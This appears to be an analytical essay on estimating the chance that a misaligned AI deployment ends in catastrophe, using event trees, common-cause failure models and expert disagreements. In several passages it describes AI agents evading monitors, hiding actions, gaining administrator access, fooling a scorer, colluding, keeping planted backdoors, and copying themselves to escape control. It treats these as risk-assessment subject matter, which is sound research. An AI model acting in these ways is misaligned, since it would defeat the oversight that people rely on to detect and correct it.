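The next table gives a low and a high value for each input. The last two columns show how r changes when that input changes and the others keep their central values.

| Branch | Low | Central | High | r if only this input changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bid for power | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1% to 9.5% | 4.5 |
| People do not stop it early | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5% to 10.1% | 4 |
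| Dependence does not hold it back | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3% to 11.3% | 9 |
| Other AI systems do not stop it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.2% to 9.5% | 3 |
| People do not reverse the loss | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 4.5% to 8.6% | 1.9 |
| All five together | | | | 0.06% to 55% | about 900 |

The low tree gives 0.0006 and the high tree gives 0.55, although no input differs by more than a factor of nine between them. The gap is large because the ratios between the high and low inputs multiply to about 920 (4.5 × 4 × 9 × 3 × 1.9).

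Physical dependence affects the result most, but only because it has the widest range. Halving any of the five inputs halves r, so an estimator learns most by studying the most uncertain one.

The width of that range also depends on the definition of C. Cotra and Lee both think an AI could in principle take control while still relying on human workers. If they are right, 0.1 is hard to justify when C is disempowerment. Raising the low value to 0.5 increases the low tree to 0.003 and reduces the ratio between the high and low trees from about 900 to about 185. For extinction, 0.1 is much easier to defend.

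Few people would choose the lowest or the highest value for every input. Five inputs with three values each give 243 combinations. If the values are equally likely and vary independently, the average result is about 6%, and roughly nine in ten results lie between 0.3% and 25%. Carlsmith's 25% and the superforecasters' pooled 0.5% both fall within that range, so people could arrive at either figure without taking an extreme view of every defence.

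### Which branches have any data

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, divide the possible evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement. The first two branches of the event tree have some evidence of each kind, including laboratory tests of misbehaviour and response times from the incidents of 2026. However, the systems in those incidents made little effort to hide from people.

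The evidence for the branch on other AI systems comes from experiments on whether models report or protect one another, but none took place in a world where people had already failed to stop a dangerous system. For the dependence branch, counts of robots and tables of what industries buy help to forecast when AI could do without people, but they don't show whether a system that still needs people would be held back in the meantime. For the last branch, whether people could reverse a loss of control, there are only comparisons with other technologies and with history.

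More records would be of limited help. Jackson and colleagues point out that incident databases often record that something happened but not which tools or abilities the AI system used. Developers may also publicise successes more readily than failures. Benchmarks can show whether a model has an ability but are a poor guide to how likely that ability is to cause harm.

Most of the estimates in the tree therefore have to come from expert judgement, and experts find it hard to give informed answers without earlier data. Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts because real ones are scarce and expensive. The workshop paper describes this as promising but warns that it is circular, since the models supplying the estimates are of the same type as those being assessed. More capable models might also bias their answers.

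### A score that predicts failures in simulations

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure something close to the first two branches. Their framework draws on theories of crime in which people do harm when motive, ability and weak control come together. They gave 13 models 29 tasks covering misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and skill at evading monitoring. They scored each factor from 0 to 1 and multiplied the three to get a loss-of-control score, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

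The researchers then tested the models on 400 simulated cases, 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent short of computer memory could shut down another agent's program to free some. In another, the agent could secretly keep a copy of malicious code it was supposed to delete. A case counted as a failure only if the agent did the harmful thing and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, missed it.

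Models with higher scores failed more often. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models. The correlation was 0.57 when comparing scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario, so there the score accounts for only about 32% of the variation.

With only thirteen models, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.54 to 0.95 for the true coefficient. Even that range is too narrow, because five of the models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and probably behave alike.

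In one experiment, Huang and colleagues retrained a Qwen model on the three motives where it scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which tricks the model was best at lowered the rate further, to 22%. The retrained model did almost as well as before on general tests of ability. This suggests that developers can use the score to find what to fix, at least for this model and these scenarios.

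The study can't supply a probability for any branch. A correlation shows whether models with higher scores fail more often, but it would be the same if every failure rate were a hundred times lower. The failure rates also come from scenarios that pushed models towards harm. In the malicious code scenario, the agent's instructions told it to archive the code in a hidden place, so a failure may show obedience to a bad instruction rather than an aim of the model's own.

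The score and the scenarios also overlap a good deal, because the researchers built each scenario around one motive, one capability and one way of evading monitoring from the list they used for the score. This makes a correlation more likely. Some parts of the score are only loosely related to danger. For example, a model that asks a clarifying question about an ambiguous request gets a higher score for curiosity, which counts as a misaligned motive.

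GPT-4.1 also judged whether each agent had taken the harmful action, so its blind spots could affect both halves of the definition of failure. Every case ended inside a contained test environment, so the study provides no evidence about the last three branches. The researchers acknowledge that they tested simulations, because a real loss of control would be visible only after containment had failed, and they call for more realistic ones.

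### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Other researchers have tried to adapt the whole nuclear method. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a workbook that takes assessors through the risks of a particular AI system. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of generators and circuit breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these. The workbook instead starts from four aspects of the system: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect.

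The assessors take these factors one at a time and ask what harm would become possible if that factor reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They look for harm from a system that succeeds at something nobody wanted as well as from one that fails at its job. They then trace the steps forward from the system to the harm, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm to its possible causes, as in a fault tree. For misuse, they might estimate the chance that the capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if somebody does.

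The assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, each covering a factor of ten or more, and one of six levels of severity. They write down their evidence and assumptions. Team members first make separate estimates, then compare their reasoning wherever the estimates differ widely, and the team keeps the highest estimate that still seems reasonable.

The workbook's results are useful for spotting dangers but can't be used directly as a value of r. Keeping the highest estimate pushes the figure up, but summarising each group of risks by its worst scenario can understate the total. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of catastrophe, the worst one has a 1% chance, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 9.6%. In 2025 the workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and studies of whether different teams reach the same answers were still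 planned.

Reporting the result of an event tree as a band avoids false precision. If each band covers a factor of ten, the central tree falls between 1% and 10%, the low tree between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the high tree above 10%. Readers can see that the three estimates differ widely, and they are less likely to mistake the central estimate of 6.3% for a measurement. Bands work less well as inputs, because multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If an estimator knows only that each of five probabilities lies between 0.1 and 1, their product could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 1.

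Bands also can't show whether the estimate is right. Flood modellers can check their predictions against records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest instead checking how much the answer changes when the inputs change, testing single parts of a model where data exist, and building several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Agreement between the models is a reason for more confidence, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter.

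This works only if the models really differ. In all three trees above, halving the chance that people fail to stop the system would halve r, but that is because all three multiply the same five branches. A model in which people and the AI system respond to each other over several months might give a different result.

The workshop participants were wary of adding detail for its own sake. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Adding branches therefore adds many more assumptions, and multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also bias the answer downwards.

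### What a tree can miss

Nobody can list every way an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Engineers can mostly specify how a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can act in many more ways and places. Participants at the workshop thought many current methods might therefore give only a lower bound on the risk, and that there was no objective test of whether a set of scenarios was complete. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that a full list is impossible and use their four categories to sample the possibilities more evenly.

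The tree avoids part of this problem because its branches describe outcomes. "People do not stop it early" covers every way of evading people, including ways nobody has thought of, although an estimator who hasn't thought of them will probably set the probability too low. A more serious problem is that some routes to catastrophe bypass a branch. The tree treats every case without a serious bid for power as safe, but people might gradually lose all influence to misaligned systems even if no system makes such a bid.

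A simple remedy is to add a chance of catastrophe for those cases, say 2%, which is another invented number. In the central tree, this adds 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 to r, raising it from 0.063 to 0.071. In the low tree, it adds 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, raising r from 0.0006 to about 0.017, nearly 28 times as high. A very low estimate of r therefore depends heavily on confidence that no important route is missing.

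A tree also describes only one sequence of events, while in a real contest the advantage can shift more than once. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models capture a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other. In the central tree, stopping the system early ends the danger, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within two days of a repair.

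In the central tree, a serious bid has a 10.5% chance of ending in catastrophe (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). If the system can try three times and nothing changes between attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 28%, and r rises from 0.063 to 0.17. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, r rises only to about 0.10. The estimate therefore depends on whether a failed bid ends the danger and how much people would learn from it.

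Researchers could build these reactions into the model or simulate the AI system and its opponents as separate agents, but both approaches need many more numbers. It may be more practical to keep the tree simple and redo it whenever the systems or the defences change. The workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

Another criticism is that accidents often don't happen as a chain of separate failures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. STPA looks at who or what is supposed to keep a process within safe limits, how they act on it, and what information they get back. Something can go wrong even if every component works as intended, because the components may work together badly.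 Chin draws a similar conclusion from the theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex, tightly connected system combine in ways nobody foresaw. He recommends traditional techniques for risks that follow a straight path from cause to harm, and STPA for the rest.

An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure. The analyst next finds the control actions that would be unsafe and works out why a controller might take them. For example, the controller may have a wrong picture of the process or get its information too late.

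The July incident shows how an event tree differs from an STPA analysis. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test run continue after the alert of 27 June. An event tree that covered only whether the alarm worked and whether somebody answered it would have recorded two successes. An STPA analyst would look at what the on-call staff believed the agents were doing, and at whether the team that had already seen the agents' message board had a reliable way to tell the on-call staff about it.

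STPA doesn't produce a probability, so it can't replace the tree. Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement with one controller. They left out groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves and situations where nobody is in overall control, and these include many of the cases that matter most for r. They consider it an open question whether their framework would apply to AGI.

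An estimator could still use STPA to find weaknesses in how people would detect and stop a system, and then revise the event tree's probability that they fail to stop it. If that probability rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the central estimate of r would rise from 0.063 to 0.088.

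## Allowing for causes that produce both a misaligned deployment and weak defences

The event tree starts from M as if it had happened in ordinary circumstances. But many circumstances that make a misaligned deployment more likely also weaken the defences. Anyone who learns that M has happened should therefore expect worse defences than they did before, so an estimate of r that assumes typical defences will usually be too low.

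### Why the same conditions can cause both

Carlsmith's report describes several conditions that make a misaligned deployment more likely and also weaken defences against it. If alignment is hard, for example, a misaligned system is more likely to be released, and people have no safe system to replace it with.

Rivalry pushes companies to release systems early, and haste leaves less time to test them before release and learn from failures afterwards. Rivalry also disadvantages people who sacrifice performance for safety, including those trying to use aligned systems for defence. Carlsmith cautions that abstract arguments about races can mislead. Drug companies, for example, compete hard without a collapse in safety standards, possibly because of regulation and legal liability.

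A system that misled its testers will probably also mislead the people who monitor it after deployment, especially if they look for the same signs as the tests did.

Carlsmith expects that an adequate response would have to address one or more of the "basic factors that gave rise to the issue", namely the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy and the number of organisations able to take the risk. All three are causes of M, so they will usually still be present when people try to correct it. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki analyse prevention and recovery separately but warn that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both.

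Shared causes are hard to allow for by intuition. Carlsmith notes that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises of his argument are true, and so may treat the premises as less closely related than they are. He also sampled values for his premises at random from ranges, which narrowed the spread of his results, but he warns that this method misses some correlations.

The average of about 6% across the 243 combinations of the event tree's inputs has the same weakness, because it is calculated with each input varying independently. If the five inputs were instead all low, all central or all high, with equal probability, the average would be about 21%.

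### A calculation with two worlds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In the careful world, P(M) is 0.05 and r is 0.05. In the careless world, P(M) is 0.6 and r is 0.5. The table follows 4,000 possible futures:

| | Careful world | Careless world | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible futures | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Futures with a misaligned deployment | 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
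| Futures with a catastrophe | 5 | 600 | 605 |

Catastrophe follows in 605 of the 1,300 futures with a misaligned deployment, so r is 46.5%. The total risk is 605 out of 4,000, or about 15%.

The careless world's value of r should count for far more than half of the average, because 12 in every 13 misaligned deployments happen in that world. Weighting the two values of r equally gives 27.5%, which is too low. Multiplying that by the average P(M), 32.5%, gives a total risk of about 9%, which is also too low.

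The general formula is

r = (average of r across worlds) + Cov / P(M)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far P(M) and r rise and fall together from one world to another. Here it is 0.0619, so r = 0.275 + 0.0619/0.325 = 0.465. If either P(M) or r were the same in every world, the covariance would be zero and the simple average would be correct. An estimator therefore only needs to separate out the conditions that change both.

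The correction can be large even for somebody who is fairly sure that the world is careful:

| Chance that the world is careful | Simple average of r | r, given M | Product of the averages | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.5% | 46.5% | 8.9% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Someone who is 90% confident that the world is careful should still put r at about 31%, because a misaligned deployment would be strong evidence that it isn't. The correction is zero only for someone who is certain whether the world is careful.

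Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk have a similar structure: 7% under Plan A, which includes ten years of safety work, and 75% under Plan E, which includes almost none. P(M) must be at least 75% under Plan E, because takeover risk cannot exceed P(M). Suppose, for illustration, that the two plans are equally likely and that P(M) is 40% under Plan A. At least 65% of misaligned deployments would then happen under Plan E. An estimate of r should therefore mostly reflect worlds like Plan E, where few people had prepared to detect or stop a misaligned system.

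### Defences that fail together

Defences can also share causes of failure. Engineers install backup equipment so that one failure does not cause an accident, but a common cause can disable the original and the backup at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance on modelling such failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

Suppose that four defences each fail 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all four fail together 0.3^4 of the time, or about 0.8%. The simplest way to allow for a shared cause is the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each defence's failures comes from one cause that defeats all of them. If q is the chance that one defence fails and n is the number of defences, then

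P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

If β is 0.2, the shared cause contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and the chance that all four fail for separate reasons adds about 0.3%. The total is 6.3%, nearly eight times the figure for independent defences. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, gives a version of the formula without the second term, which would lower the total here only to 6%.

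| Number of defences | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9.6% | 11.8% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 15.0% |

Going from four defences to eight makes almost no difference once β is 0.2, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Replacing one of the four with a defence that shared no cause of failure with the others would help much more, cutting the chance that all four fail from 6.3% to 2.2%. Improving all four so that each failed only 20% of the time would cut it to 4.1%.

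The model also gives the conditional probabilities needed for an event tree. With β at 0.2, the first defence fails 30% of the time. The second fails 39% of the time if the first has failed, the third 63% of the time if the first two have failed, and the fourth 86% of the time if the first three have failed. Using 30% in all four branches would implicitly assume that the defences fail independently.

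Nuclear regulators face a related problem when equipment breaks. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) covers assessments in which analysts enter observed failures into a plant's risk model to calculate how serious the event was. The analysts have to decide whether the cause of one failure could also have disabled similar equipment. People investigating an AI incident should likewise ask whether the cause of a failure could also have disabled the defences that did not fail.

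The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes the shared cause defeats every defence. Nuclear analysts also use models with separate probabilities for causes that defeat two components, three components and so on. They can estimate these probabilities from records of past equipment failures. Nobody has a comparable record for defences against misaligned AI, so any value of β for AI is a guess.

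Nuclear analysts look for shared causes of failure by checking what components have in common, such as their design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. An estimator could similarly ask whether the defences against a misaligned AI rely on the same underlying model, training data or security team, or on the same company's willingness to act.

### Accidents that go around the containment building

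In some reactor accidents, the event that damages the core also lets radioactive material escape. Engineers call this containment bypass. For example, a pipe carrying reactor water may break outside the containment building. The reactor then loses coolant, which can damage the core, and radioactive material can escape through the break even if the building stays intact.

Accidents that bypass the containment can account for most of the danger even if they are a small share of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of core damage accidents leave the containment with a 2% chance of failing, and that the other 5% bypass it. The overall chance of a release is then 6.9%, and bypass accidents cause nearly three-quarters of the releases. Testing the strength of the building would reveal nothing about them. The NRC's study of five American plants estimated separately how much radioactive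 material would escape from the Surry plant in a containment bypass and in a late containment failure.

A single event can also damage the reactor and delay the emergency response. In 2004 the NRC's *An Approach for Estimating the Frequencies of Various Containment Failure Modes* set out a quick way to estimate large early releases. The method normally excludes late containment failures, because people nearby have had time to leave, but it counts those that follow an earthquake or high winds, which can also stop people from evacuating.

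A misaligned system could bypass defences in a similar way. If an AI agent gains administrator access to its developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, that access may let it both escape and change the records investigators rely on.

A war could make a misaligned deployment more likely and also weaken the defences against it. Carlsmith mentions military conflict as a situation in which some people might knowingly accept a substantial risk of disaster from their own AI systems. Governments at war would also find it harder to share warnings or agree to shut systems down.

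The simplest way to include these cases is to give them a separate path that skips the defences they defeat. Spreading them across the ordinary branches would hide them, and an estimator might then wrongly assume that the defences could stop the resulting accidents.

### What alignment methods have in common

The leading methods for aligning AI systems also share weaknesses. In Dung and Mai (2025), *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, the researchers compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail. Five of the methods are:

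- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds of answers they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then change them.

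The table shows whether each condition could defeat each method, according to Dung and Mai:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systems start deceiving people early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
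| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three methods that are cheapest to add to current training (the first three columns) have almost identical weaknesses. Only the last condition would defeat both debate and representation engineering, but nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. The other two methods avoid more of the conditions but cost much more. They are Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier parts for AI systems. Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies would pay for either,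 so developers in a hurry would tend to use the methods most likely to fail together.

These entries are theoretical judgements, which the researchers call exploratory and uncertain. "Yes" means only that the condition creates more than a negligible chance of failure. The researchers cite one experiment on joint failure, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that standard alignment methods, used together, could not reliably remove a planted backdoor that made a model misbehave whenever its instructions contained a particular trigger.

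Dung and Mai also show how much the chance of every method failing depends on whether the methods fail independently. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 10 billion cases if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. Under the beta-factor model, if only 1% of each method's failures had a cause shared by all ten, all ten would fail about once in 1,000 cases.

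The comparison covers methods for building aligned systems, so it mainly concerns P(M). But several of the conditions that would make those methods fail would also weaken defences after deployment. If checking an AI's work is not much easier than doing it, people will struggle both to train the system well and to notice what it is doing after release. Collusion could defeat both an AI that rates answers in training and one that monitors a deployed system. A sudden jump in capabilities could leave both the training methods and the defenders behind. These conditions would therefore raise r as well as P(M).

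Some plans assume that the causes of misalignment don't also greatly weaken the defences against it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that even if developers can't solve alignment for early AGI systems, they can still catch and fix misalignment. That could be true if alignment fails for ordinary reasons, such as mistakes in the training data. It is less convincing if alignment fails because systems have learned to deceive people, since the same ability would help them avoid being caught.

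*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a related criticism of Google's April 2025 safety plan. The post lists eight conditions the plan needs and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is false. It recommends conditions with alternatives, and cites a part of Google's plan that could work if either Google aligns an early AI system or misalignment turns out to be easy to spot. Such alternatives help less if the same cause can make them all fail. For example, a system that deceives people well would be hard to align and hard to catch.

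### Cases where the link runs the other way

Some conditions make M more likely but r lower. If weaker systems mostly misbehave where people can correct them, as Carlsmith expects, a world with many weak systems could have many misaligned deployments that do little harm.

Suppose the values of r in the earlier example are swapped, so that P(M) is 0.6 and r is 0.05 in a world of weak systems, and P(M) is 0.05 and r is 0.5 in a world of cunning ones. If the two worlds are equally likely, r is about 8.5% overall, far below the simple average of 27.5%. The total risk is 2.75%. Multiplying the average P(M) by the average r would again give about 9%, which is more than three times too high.

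Warning shots may also strengthen the defences, so a high P(M) in one year could lead to a lower r in the next. This effect applies only to estimates for later deployments, because the first system faces the defences that already exist.

Deployments that pass without catastrophe are also evidence about which world we are in. In the original two-world example, M alone makes the careless world 12 times as likely as the careful one. Suppose five misaligned systems have since finished running without catastrophe, and each had an independent chance of causing one equal to its world's r. The careful world is then about twice as likely as the careless one, and r for a sixth system falls to about 20%. This reasoning applies only to systems of similar capability that have finished running, because a system waiting for an opportunity could still cause a catastrophe.

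Estimates of r based on known cases of misalignment are too low for a different reason, because they leave out the cases nobody caught, which are more likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people detect 60 out of 100 misaligned deployments early, and that catastrophe follows 2% of those but 30% of the other 40. Then r is about 13%, but a researcher with complete data on only the detected cases would estimate 2%. Anyone estimating r therefore has to decide whether M means that a misaligned deployment has happened or that people know it has. Catastrophe is much less likely in the second case, because detection has already succeeded.

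### Conditioning on M and causing it

When r is high given M, this is partly because M is evidence that the world is careless. One developer's decision to deploy a misaligned system wouldn't create that carelessness, so r doesn't measure how much danger the decision would add.

Suppose that somebody caused a misaligned deployment regardless of whether the world was careful or careless. The two worlds would still be equally likely, so the chance of catastrophe would be 27.5%, the simple average that was wrong for r. Without the extra deployment, the risk would already be 15.1%, because other developers might deploy misaligned systems anyway. The deployment therefore adds about 12 percentage points, far less than the 46.5% chance of catastrophe that an observer should expect after hearing that M had happened.

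The 12-point figure assumes that two misaligned systems are no more dangerous than one. If each had an independent chance of causing a catastrophe, the deployment would add about 20 points. It would also add more in the careless world than in the careful one. On these numbers, then, it is a poor excuse to say that others will deploy dangerous systems anyway, as people commonly do. The excuse would be better if careless worlds were already almost certain to end in catastrophe.

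If a government could change the conditions themselves, turning the careless world into the careful one, the risk would fall from 30% to 0.25%. This is a 120-fold reduction, because P(M) would fall by a factor of 12 and r by a factor of 10. Counting only the fall in P(M) would give a 12-fold reduction.

One developer's release can also change the conditions for everyone else. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which one company takes more risk to get ahead and its competitors respond by doing the same. Suppose a release raises the chance of a careless world from 50% to 60%. The total risk then rises from about 15% to 18%, even if the released system is perfectly aligned.

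## Finding out why two estimates disagree

Two people with very different values of r may disagree about one thing or several, and you can't tell which from the two numbers alone. You can find out by checking that both are estimating the same event, finding the step of the estimate where they differ most, and asking what each believes about that step.

Definitions are the first thing to check, because the gap between two estimates can disappear once both use the same ones. Even when the wording is identical, people can read it differently. All the reviewers of Carlsmith's report answered the same questions, but one superforecaster gave two sets of answers, one for each of two readings of "strategic awareness".

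### Splitting the gap by step

If two people split r into the same steps, the ratio between their values of r is the product of the ratios at each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step has a share of the gap:

share of a step = log(p/q) / log(r₁/r₂)

where p and q are the two people's probabilities for that step. The table does this for two pairs who answered Carlsmith's last three questions.

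| Step | Carlsmith ÷ pooled superforecasters | Share of gap | Kokotajlo ÷ Thorstad | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% ÷ 25% = 2.6 | 25% | 90% ÷ 30% = 3 | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 40% ÷ 5% = 8 | 53% | 95% ÷ 0.5% = 190 | 83% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% ÷ 40% = 2.4 | 22% | 98% ÷ 98% = 1 | 0% |
| All three | 49 | 100% | 570 | 100% |

About half of the first gap and most of the second come from disagreement over whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. If Thorstad changed only that answer, to Kokotajlo's 95%, his r would rise from 0.0015 to 0.28. Changing only his answer on damage would raise it to 0.0044.

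The split covers only r, not the total risk. The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about 2 million times Thorstad's. The largest single factor comes from the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones, to which Kokotajlo gave 75% and Thorstad 0.1%, a ratio of 750. Even if the two agreed on r, their totals would still differ by a factor of about 3,500.

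Splitting the estimates can also reveal a disagreement when the totals match. Aschenbrenner and the first anonymous reviewer both have an r of about 0.06. Aschenbrenner thought a trillion dollars of damage fairly likely (65%) but expected people to recover from it (20% for disempowerment if the damage occurred). The anonymous reviewer thought such damage unlikely (10%) but expected it to lead to disempowerment if it occurred (90%).

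The anonymous reviewer and Aschenbrenner may share a belief that people would respond, but they applied it to different steps. The reviewer was optimistic that warning shots would let people prevent the damage, and Aschenbrenner that people would stop the AI after it. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, suggested making warning shots a separate question, which would have made this easier to see.

On a log scale, the gap between 0.1% and 0.01% is also as large as the gap between 50% and 5%, although the second gap matters far more to most decisions. When both estimates are tiny, it may not be worth finding out why they differ.

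### The beliefs behind the disempowerment step

Thorstad wanted a better argument that systems with many different aims would seek power. His later paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to the mathematical results that people cite for this claim. Doubts of this kind explain his 0.1% for the third premise. They can't explain his 0.5% for disempowerment, because by that step the systems have already sought power and done enormous damage. He gave that figure because he also doubts whether permanent disempowerment could happen at all.

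Someone trying to resolve the disagreement could ask Thorstad which part of the catastrophe he finds so unlikely. He might think that no system could gain control over nearly everyone, or that people would eventually win control back. In the second case, he could still accept a fairly high chance that people lose control for decades.

Aschenbrenner put the probability at 20%, mainly because he expected rival AI systems and armies to keep a misaligned system in check. He also thought societies were far too cautious about new technology and would therefore shut down a dangerous system quickly. He cited the Covid-19 pandemic, when authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a more infectious variant was spreading. In 2020, no country tried human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, although the first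 country to do so might have had a vaccine six months sooner. He argued that if competitive pressure could not overcome caution then, it might not do so with AI.

Carlsmith agreed that this was somewhat reassuring, but he thought Aschenbrenner was assuming that people would correct every seizure of power short of a world takeover. A system might copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money, or persuade a company to work for it. Carlsmith thought people might never deal with such cases and would live with them, as they do with many other problems.

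Kokotajlo and Soares expected a poor response. Kokotajlo thought that much of other people's optimism depended on warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to happen in many ways. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls Covid-19 a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and predicts that societies will waste it. His test case is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. He thinks this research has dubious benefits and only a handful of academics defending it. He doubts that governments would stop AI research, which has huge companies behind it, if they can't stop gain-of-function research.

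Soares and Aschenbrenner draw opposite lessons from the same pandemic, and both could be right. Authorities were strict about vaccines, which needed their approval before use. Soares is complaining about research that was already under way and that somebody needed to step in and stop. An AI system that needed a licence before release would probably be treated with the same caution as the vaccines, while one already earning money for its owner would be more like the research. An estimator could therefore ask whether the law, when the system is running, will require approval in advance or depend on somebody stepping in.

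Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling but again cited the strong reaction to nuclear accidents, which were much smaller disasters. He imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before people regained control. He expected that to bring research bans and even threats to bomb other countries' computing centres. Soares agreed that it might, but thought such an event very unlikely, because he expected AI to pass quickly through the narrow range of ability where it could do great damage but not yet take over. By then they were disagreeing about how likely such an event was, rather than how competent governments are.

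Carlsmith also suggested turning the rest of the disagreement into predictions. Soares expected that if a company saw its AI system planning to kill everyone, it would retrain the system until the plans stopped appearing and then carry on. Carlsmith expected a much bigger reaction to anything so blatant, though he was less sure about subtler signs. OpenAI's response to the July 2026 break-in partly matched both predictions, since the company withdrew the main model involved and planned to train later ones against the behaviour. The agents in that episode were trying to fool a scorer, so it is only weak evidence about how a company would react to a plan to kill everyone.

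### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith gave 95% to his last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' pooled answer was 40%. Almost none of the superforecasters individually gave an answer near 40%. Of the 21 who answered alone in September 2022, nine gave 95% or more and eight gave 20% or less. The ten who were also AI experts had a median of 20%, and the other eleven had a median of 95%.

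The AI experts' median r was about a sixteenth of the other group's. If r ends at disempowerment, leaving out the last premise, their median was about a seventh of the other group's. So part of what looked like the experts' greater confidence in the defences was a different view of how much would be lost if the defences failed.

The last premise combines a prediction about what the AI would want with a moral judgement about a world it ran. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who gave the premise 80%, thought that in some of these futures people should have handed power to the AI but didn't. Aschenbrenner gave 50%, partly because he expected any AI that took over to be only slightly misaligned. He compared the likely result to a disfavoured political party coming to power.

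He also thought an AI's values might be no worse than ours. Evolution, a crude process, produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so perhaps training would too. He couldn't tell whether the AI's values would be worse, so he halved the probability.

Carlsmith replied that he did not expect a system trained to maximise clicks on a website to end up with anything like human morality. He thought its aims would most likely have nothing to do with what people care about, which would be bad enough if it pursued them with great power. He suspected that the remaining disagreement was about the nature of morality, and more forecasting would not settle that.

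*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in AI-risk arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. These categories help because each kind of premise needs a different remedy. People can resolve a disagreement over a definition by agreeing on one, and over a fact by checking the evidence, but if they disagree over a moral premise they may have to report two results. With the moral premise left out, the disempowerment step accounts for more than two-thirds of the remaining gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters'.

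### The multiple-stage fallacy

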